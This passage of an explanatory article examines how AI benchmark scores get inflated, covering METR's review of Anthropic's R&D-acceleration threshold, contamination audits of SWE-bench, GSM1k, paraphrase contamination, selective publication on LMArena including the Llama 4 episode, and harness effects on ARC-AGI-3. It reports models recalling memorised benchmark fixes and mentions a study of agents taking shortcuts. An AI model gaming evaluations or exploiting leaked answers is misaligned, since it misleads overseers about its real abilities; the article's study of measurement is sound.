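| Private version of Anthropic's August report, central estimate | Just below 2 |
| METR's calculation from one leading indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI scores with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

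Suppose the earlier pace was 15 AECI points a year. A factor of 1.9 would then mean 28.5 points in a year and a factor of 2 would mean 30, so a difference of 1.5 points would decide whether the threshold was met. On the public ECI, the 90 per cent interval for o1-mini alone is 5 points wide. Under the same assumption, the 95 per cent interval in METR's main analysis would run from 22.5 to 42 points a year.

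That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not uncertainty from the choice of which models to include. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This is the problem of arbitrary units again. Without falsifying anything, a developer that wanted to stay under the threshold could pick a defensible method that gave a low result, and one that wanted to look fast could pick a method that gave a high result.

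The apparent increase also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, the later increase would look larger than it really was. The baseline in the policy is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, which could be a harder standard to meet.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor basis for judging Anthropic's progress. The second explanation would mean that the rivals' tuning had made a real acceleration look smaller. Nobody has established which explanation is right.

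On the threshold's second condition, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

### METR's verdict and the redactions

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models covered, those that existed on 15 July, were low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and hadn't seen the redacted evidence, thinks the threshold "has already been crossed".

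METR's disagreement with Anthropic was mostly about presentation. In the private version of the August report, Anthropic conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though it considered its central estimate more likely too high than too low. METR's own central estimate from the AECI was also just under 2. Brinsa recounts that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was more reassuring and left out how close the estimate was to two.

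METR had earlier found a smaller problem of this kind in its review of Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated R&D was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate. Among other things, Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer. That error favoured the reassuring conclusion, but a single miscounted response could easily be an accident.

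Outsiders can't settle the matter because they can't see most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that a redaction affected its conclusions, and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

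Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is plausible, since any competitor would value a method that doubles the pace of progress. Redaction would also suit a company that wanted to weaken the public case that AI progress is accelerating. But such a company would have had little reason to give METR access, or to tell investors that it might soon reach the threshold.

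The evaluator has its own incentives. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

A developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for AI R&D among the changes since the previous report. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He expects AI companies to modify or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to treat a dangerous model as having crossed one even if it technically hasn't.

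### The index or its components

Developers clearly care about the component benchmarks. The fifteen most popular entries that Baack and colleagues found are all individual benchmarks rather than composite indices. At least four of them (GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified, Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU) are also part of the ECI. If a developer inflates one of these scores for a launch announcement, the inflated result can end up in the index even if nobody at the company has thought about the index.

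There is much less evidence that anyone has targeted a composite index. Artificial Analysis uses private test sets partly to prevent gaming, but this precaution isn't evidence that anyone has tried to game its scores.

Whoever builds an index can also affect the result by choosing what goes into it. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more programming and agentic tasks than the public ECI, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. On an early version of the AECI, Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, appeared to represent six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates put it roughly on trend on the public ECI, but a commenter on Todd's essay pointed out that those estimates were converted from AECI scores, so they are weak evidence that the two indices give different results. Favouring programming tasks is reasonable if the aim is to detect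 AI that can do AI research.

The choice of models also affects the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. A developer that withholds its best models, whatever its reason, can therefore make its progress look slower from outside. In this case, Anthropic gave METR the scores.

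A composite index can understate the ability a threshold is meant to track, as it may have done with one of those internal models, "Model 2". Mowshowitz notes that the AECI put Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, equal to about a month of progress. On a test of diagnosing problems that had come up in Anthropic's own work, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't bother to give Model 2 a range of general skills because its job was narrower. If so, the AECI understated the ability most relevant to automating AI research, though nobody was trying to lower the score.

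## Training a model towards a known test

Most of the benchmarks that developers advertise are public, so anyone who trains a model can read the questions and often the answers. The most direct way to raise a score, deliberately or accidentally, is to train on the test items. Developers can also train on reworded copies of the items, or on thousands of other tasks of the same type. Even without training on any of this material, they can adjust the model repeatedly until its score goes up. The less direct methods are harder to detect, and some teach the model something useful.

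### Test items in the training data

Contamination often starts by accident. Developers train models on text from much of the web, which includes public benchmarks along with copies, discussions and solutions. A model trained on a question and its answer may later reproduce the answer, or remember just enough to choose correctly between two approaches. Its score on that question rises, but its ability to answer others improves little, though it may learn something useful for them from a worked solution.

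SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that developers have cited in many launch announcements, shows how hard it is to avoid training a model towards a known test. The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. Each task is based on a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the request and the project's code from before the request was dealt with, and must change the code to resolve it. Hidden tests then check that the change works and that nothing else has broken.

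OpenAI's main worry in 2024 was that SWE-bench made models look too weak. One hidden test, for example, required a warning message with exact wording that was not given in the request. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer found a serious flaw, which removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks. It released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024. GPT-4o solved 33.2 per cent of these, compared with 16 per cent of the original benchmark. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

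### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9 per cent, but it had risen only 6 points in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) concludes that 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks had serious flaws.

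The most common flaw, in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was a test that required details the request didn't specify. One test imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution would fail if it gave the function any other name. In another 18.8 per cent of tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One request described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

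About 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, so a model that always wrote correct code but missed the hidden requirements would score at most about 84 per cent. The best models were already close to that limit, and scores above it would mostly reflect knowledge of those requirements.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in some cases it seems to have used details from its training data. One task, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called edit_only that the request didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. Some of these successes may have been good guesses, since programmers often choose predictable names.

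OpenAI then checked for exposure more widely by having GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach along the way. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix for one task from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of a fix when given only the task's identifier. All three models had almost certainly trained on some of the material. But OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model could recall, and a model that can recall a fix under persistent questioning may not use it in an ordinary test. OpenAI did report evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen.

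On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It concluded that higher scores "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities". The audit supports this for the last few points near the top, but it doesn't show that exposure to the benchmark produced the whole climb from 33 to 81 per cent. OpenAI already thought models were probably contaminated when the score was 33 per cent.

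### The replacement had similar problems

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track the new test on its public dashboard. The best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

OpenAI then audited this test too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*).

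A score of 80.3 per cent means passing about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of the passes came from broken ones. The engineers judged that about 69 tasks, or 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, were broken mainly because their tests accepted incomplete fixes, which made them too easy. Even if the model passed all of those, at least 36 passes came from tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading instructions. The model may have remembered the solutions to these tasks or made lucky guesses. OpenAI's earlier checks had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though it was rarer and milder.

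Developers have kept publishing these scores with warnings attached. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk beside the SWE-Bench Pro score to disclose evidence of memorisation. Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote. Epoch AI now labels the older test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, though the test remains a component of the ECI.

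### GSM1k and the drop on new questions

One way to measure how many points a model gained from having seen a test's questions is to write a new test that matches the old one and see how far scores fall. Researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a school mathematics test that OpenAI published in 2021. They took the idea from a 2019 remake of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) call the new test GSM1k in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones of similar difficulty, without help from a language model. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The team also matched the sizes of the answers, because large numbers are harder for models. They kept 1,205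 of the 2,108 initial problems, and didn't release them at first so that they wouldn't end up in training data too.

The comparison only works if the two tests are equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, barely better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier. Two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predated GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

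Scores fell by up to 8 per cent on the new problems, but the drop varied a lot between families of models.

| Models | Change from GSM8K to GSM1k |
|---|---|
| Phi and most Mistral models | Consistent drops across nearly all sizes and versions |
| Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama | The same pattern, but weaker |
| GPT, Gemini and Claude | Little or no drop; several Claude models did slightly better |
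| Many lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard | Substantial drops |

Zhang and colleagues saw the last group as evidence of Goodhart's law. But even models with large drops in score had learned some mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6 per cent lower on the new problems and still solved more than half of them.

The leading models might have done well because their developers filtered the data more carefully, or because strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the answers. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one model.

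They also checked whether memorization explained the drops, by measuring how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One Mistral-based model, Math-Shepherd, had one of the largest drops even though it didn't seem to have memorized the text especially well. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. So a small leak doesn't always inflate a score, and scores can be inflated for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark, or picked the version of a model that did best on it.

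These results describe models from mid-2024 on a test that is now far too easy. The frontier models' small drops from GSM8K to GSM1k are good evidence that they weren't relying on memorised answers to GSM8K, but they can't show how much the models had practised. GSM1k imitates GSM8K so closely that practice on thousands of similar problems would raise both scores and leave only a small gap between them.

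### Reworded and translated questions

Developers usually remove test items from training data by searching for matching text. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words or word fragments for GPT-3 and matching strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. A paraphrase can get past such a filter, and so can a translation, which changes nearly every word but keeps the problem the same. A model trained on either can learn how to solve the test item without training on its original text.

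In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded test items in Olmo 3's training data, which the model's developers publish. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1 per cent sample of the much larger first-stage data. Software found the passages closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model then judged whether learning to solve the passage would be enough to solve the item.

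They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming competitions. The best single filter they tried would have removed only 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces matches. All the filters together would have removed 11 per cent of the CodeForces matches and 0.6 per cent of the MBPP matches. Many of these matches probably have nothing to do with the benchmark. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which a programming course might naturally set too.

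Matches in the data don't prove scores are inflated, so the researchers also ran a training experiment. They split three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies of one half, and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. All scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark and training material | Score before | Practised half | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
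| MuSR (multi-step reasoning), exact copies | 66 | 88 | 87 | 28 → 28 |
| MuSR, reworked copies | 66 | 88 | 88 | 28 → 30 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), exact copies | 37 | 48 | 43 | 50 → 50 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 37 | 39 | 36 | 50 → 49 |
| MBPP (Python exercises), exact copies | 46 | 63 | 49 | 55 → 49 |
| MBPP, reworded copies | 46 | 55 | 54 | 55 → 67 |

On MuSR, Olmo 3 improved as much on questions it hadn't practised as on those it had. A new test written to match MuSR would therefore probably have shown no drop in score. Olmo 3 barely improved on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, but this is weak evidence because its scores there were close to chance both before and after training. The MBPP result was nearly the opposite of the MuSR one. Training on exact copies of MBPP questions mostly helped with those questions, whereas training on reworded copies raised the score on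 HumanEval, a separate programming test, by 12 points. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's original training data already contained exact copies of about half the test.

The training examples included reasoning written by a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so some of the gains may reflect the quality of that reasoning. To better match real conditions, the researchers mixed reworked MuSR questions into ordinary training data at the rate they had estimated for MBPP, about 4 in 10,000 examples for each practised question. Three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unpractised half than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, more than half of this gap arose because the clean version got worse late in training. All three models were small, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large in frontier models.

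Ganhotra cites Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found performance gaps of 32 to 62.5 per cent between the HumanEval and MBPP items most similar to the training data and those least similar. This is consistent with exposure to similar problems raising scores, but problems that appear often in training data may also just be easier.

### Practice on similar tasks

A developer can also teach a model the format and usual methods of a test task without training it on any of the benchmark's items, even reworded ones. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) doesn't regard this as misconduct, but found that it can badly distort comparisons between models.

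The study covered 56 models with public weights, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, none of them officially trained beyond the first, general stage. It compared models from before and after November 2023, because developers began around then to report practices such as adding question-and-answer material to general training data. The two main benchmarks were GSM8K and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

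A newer model might do better just because it used more computing power, so they fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is the model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. Below a threshold c, extra computing power doesn't help, and above it α sets how quickly accuracy rises. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average accuracy advantage of newer models at the same computing power.

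Then they gave every model the same extra training before each test. For MMLU this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Each model trained on the material three times, which took very little computing power compared with its original training. If the newer models had more underlying ability, they should have stayed ahead of the older ones.

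| Average advantage, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7 | 19 |
| The same comparison after equal preparation | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |
| Older models with practice over the same models without it | 9 | 22 |
| The same comparison after equal preparation | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

The lead disappeared because the older models gained far more from the preparation, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained in a similar way. In the lower half of the table, the researchers deliberately created a similar lead by giving some older models practice, then removed it in the same way. Models trained with more computing power still scored higher after the preparation.

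A separate test suggests that memorised questions weren't the cause. The usual way to score the ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks is to check which answer a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no real lead when scored this way. When the researchers had models choose from listed options, as in MMLU, newer models led by 11 or 12 points on the same questions. Scoring MMLU by likely continuation instead removed most of their lead there. The newer models were better at multiple choice, but didn't necessarily have more knowledge.

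Equal preparation also changed how families of models compared. Beforehand, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three followed much the same trend. The apparent improvement since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of computing power shrank about sixfold.

These are small models by current standards, and the study ends in 2024. But *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found something similar with a different method. It compared base models with versions that had extra training for reasoning. The extra training appeared to add 27 points on average, but nearly all of that gain vanished once reinforcement learning had made the models equally familiar with the task. Gains sometimes lasted when a model had learned from a much stronger one.

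### Tuning against the reported score

A developer can keep every test question and every similar task out of the training data and still fit a model to a benchmark. Suppose it trains one model on each of two data mixtures, keeps the one that scores better on the benchmark, and makes its next decision the same way. Each score carries a little information about the test, and the developer's choices build that information into the model. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts by AI agents, describes this as a leak through the evaluator rather than the data.

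Some of the resulting gain is real, because a better mixture of data should also help on other tests. The rest is luck with a particular set of questions. Suppose a decision makes no real difference, but chance moves each option's score with a standard deviation of 1 point. Picking the higher of two scores then adds 1/√π, or about 0.56 points, on average. Ten such decisions would add 5.6 points if all the luck carried over from one to the next, though in practice some would be lost. None of this gain would show up on new questions.

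Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures through extensive trials on benchmarks. This is ordinary engineering, because developers need some way to tell whether a change has helped. It becomes a problem when a developer then reports the model's score on the same benchmark as if the benchmark had not influenced the model's development.

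### Whether practice is just learning

Developers can reasonably reply that practising useful tasks makes anyone better at them. A customer who needs programming help benefits from a model that has practised programming, and it would be strange to penalise the model for it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this training to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban it, and athletes came to see it as a good way to train.

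Training towards a known test is easiest to defend when the practised skill is one people want. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for models that operate a computer through typed commands, a skill many people want models to have. As a sensible precaution against copied questions, the tasks were checked for shared text, near-duplicates and similar meaning against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. These included Terminal-Bench, versions of which count towards both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index. But even a perfect check for copies wouldn't show how far the skill extends beyond tasks of that kind.

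Finding that out requires testing the model on different tasks. The HumanEval result supports the developers' reply, because training on reworded exercises from one programming test improved performance on another, but the multiple-choice result counts against it, because skill at picking from listed options is a poor measure of how much a model knows.

Training a model towards one test can make it worse at others. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compared a small Qwen model with a version that its developers had tuned for research on ageing. The tuned version's accuracy on its main specialist test rose from 22 to 63 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 70 to 7 per cent on GSM8K and from 38 to 22 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The two models differed in several ways, so practice on the test's format may not explain all of these changes. Large developers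 also train on many kinds of task at once, which should make such severe losses less likely. Still, anyone who saw only the specialist score would have thought the tuned version was better.

The new tasks should be related to the practice tasks without being too similar. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents learn from experience in business tasks, sets five practice tasks and five test tasks in the same imaginary company. It warns that if the practice tasks show the exact procedure the test requires, an agent can improve by reusing a template. If the two sets have nothing in common, a lack of improvement is not evidence about the agent's ability to learn. The benchmark therefore spreads individual rules across the practice tasks and combines them in new ways in the test.

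Transfer to other tasks matters less to a customer who only wants school mathematics problems solved. But a forecaster would have been wrong to take the newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K as a sign of deeper progress, because a small amount of training on such problems gave the older models the same skill.

Spiesberger and colleagues raise a broader version of the developers' reply, that models may not need to generalise far if developers can train them on every common task. This is close to Burnham's contingent world, where a model can be very useful even though its index value is a poor guide to work that nobody has thought to train for, such as a new kind of scientific research.

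## Choosing which results to submit and publish

A published score can go up even if no model gets better, because developers usually choose which results the public sees. The simplest way to raise a score this way is to test several versions of a model and publish only the highest result.

### The best of ten equal candidates

Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, each with a true score of 1,200 on some leaderboard. Each measured score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten measured scores is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the true score, or about 1,215. If the developer publishes that score, about 15 points of it come from luck, and the version that earned it will probably score about 15 points lower if someone tests it again.

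Each extra candidate adds less than the one before.

| Equally good candidates | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the true value | Gain if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 19 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Candidates usually differ in real quality too, so picking the top scorer is partly sensible. If true scores and measurement error each have a standard deviation of 10, measured scores have a standard deviation of about 14, and the best of ten should score about 22 points above average. The chosen model would be about 11 points better than the average candidate, and its score would be about 11 points too high. It makes sense to keep that model, but the developer should test it again and publish the new score.

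### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Developers could do something close to this on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes, which later became LMArena and now calls itself Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π_i and assumes that

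P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

On Arena's scale, a model rated 50 points above another should win about 57 per cent of their contests, and one rated 100 points above should win about 64 per cent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the site using records of about 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. The public data leave out private models, so the team also collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, 10 to Google and one to the start-up Reka, and found none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for vision models, for a total of 43.

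These counts are approximate, since models can be wrong about who made them. They also cover the period just before Meta released Llama 4, which may make Meta look more unusual than it was. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and had already asked the organisers why one of those models appeared so rarely.

The paper's simulations show that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer can test privately. But the paper is inconsistent about the size of the gain. Its summary gives about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while its detailed account gives about 50 points from 20. For those gains, the versions' scores would need standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. In its reply, Arena objected that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. Arena estimated that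 testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

An experiment on the live site gives a better idea of how much scores vary by chance. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals, about 20 points either way, overlapped. They do, and a 17-point gap between identical copies isn't surprising. But a developer that can hide the lower score can still benefit from the gap. If these are 95 per cent intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies should score about 22 points too high. Arena's estimate may be lower because it assumes more votes for each model.

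The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is probably too big to be luck alone, so a developer that released the higher scorer would be releasing a model that voters really did prefer. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best models. That is fair if the site's voters want the same things as a model's other users.

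Arena also denied favouring any developer. It said that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. It also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. An older LMArena page, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, describes the site's work with developers. But Arena promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear about this.

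### Who receives the voters' prompts

A developer that runs its own model for the site can keep every prompt the model receives, so private testing gives it data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the site's data, Google received 19.2 per cent, and the 83 models with downloadable weights but not fully open development received 29.7 per cent between them. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34 per cent of all contests, while the highest share for a Reka model was 3.3 per cent. Arena said that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

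Past prompts help to predict future ones, since 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To test how useful such data might be, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different data mixtures and compared each with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Share of training data from the leaderboard | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
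| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena's site. The model's win rate on it more than doubled while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell slightly, so the improvement didn't carry over to general knowledge. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6 per cent correlation with the leaderboard's. That makes some gain on the real site likely, but the correlation was measured across existing models and doesn't show that a model trained for one would gain as much on the other.

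### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. In a post that the software developer Willison reproduced, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmed Al-Dahle, announced that an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on LMArena. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled that version experimental, but many people assumed it was the one they could download.

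The version of Maverick tested on LMArena was one that Meta had customised. *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a report that Meta's fine print described this version as "optimized for conversationality". LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its contests. According to The Decoder (2025), the model gave longer answers in them, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. When LMArena tested the unmodified Maverick, it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AIChief (2025).

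Meta denied cheating and called its submission normal experimentation, Shapiro reports. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the company had fudged Llama 4's results, according to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the news site TNW. Meta was entitled to experiment with a chattier model, but it should not have used that model's score to advertise a different one at launch.

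### What Arena changed

In May, LMArena (2025) published its first policy after the dispute, which allowed any developer to test several versions of a model before release. If a developer tested more than 10 at once, the winner's score would be provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July, all the votes behind the public leaderboard.

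Arena's April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), deals with the Llama 4 problem more directly. A developer that offers a model on the site before its official release must confirm in writing that the public will get an identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model. Under Arena's newer policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score is also preliminary if it is based on anonymous tests from before the release, however many versions the developer tried.

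*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly recommended keeping every score public permanently and capping private versions at perhaps three at a time. Arena hasn't adopted either rule. It still gives developers their private results and lets them withdraw a model, so readers can't see how many lower-scoring versions went unpublished.

New votes only partly correct a lucky score if the site keeps the old ones. If it pooled 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 new ones, three-fifths of the lucky gain would remain. Even if the site discarded the old votes, any advantage from tuning a model to voters' tastes would remain, because the new voters probably like the same things.

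### One model with many scores

A developer with only one model can still have several scores to choose from, because the score depends on the prompt, the available tools, the time allowed for reasoning and the number of attempts. It also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and controls what information is kept from one step to the next.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules a player must work out without instructions, shows how much a harness can affect results. ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

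| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness at maximum effort. Its best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. ARC Prize sees the two harnesses as measuring different things: the standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A customer who will use those features may care more about the Provider Adapter result, and TNW notes that any developer can use them.

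The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compared scores from different harnesses. It listed 99.9 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, while Astra's came from a newer one, which a footnote disclosed. With the standard harness for both, the gap is 55 points instead of 92. According to a comment on kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI estimated that Sol would get about 30 per cent with the newer harness, which would make the gap about 70 points. Astra scored much higher in all of these comparisons, so the table exaggerated a real improvement.

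Harnesses don't always matter this much. On LibraryDesignBench, a test of how well AI agents design software libraries, Snorkel AI reports that Astra scored 45.1 per cent with one harness and 44.1 per cent with another. ARC-AGI-3 is probably unusually sensitive to the harness because a player has to remember what it has worked out over a long game.

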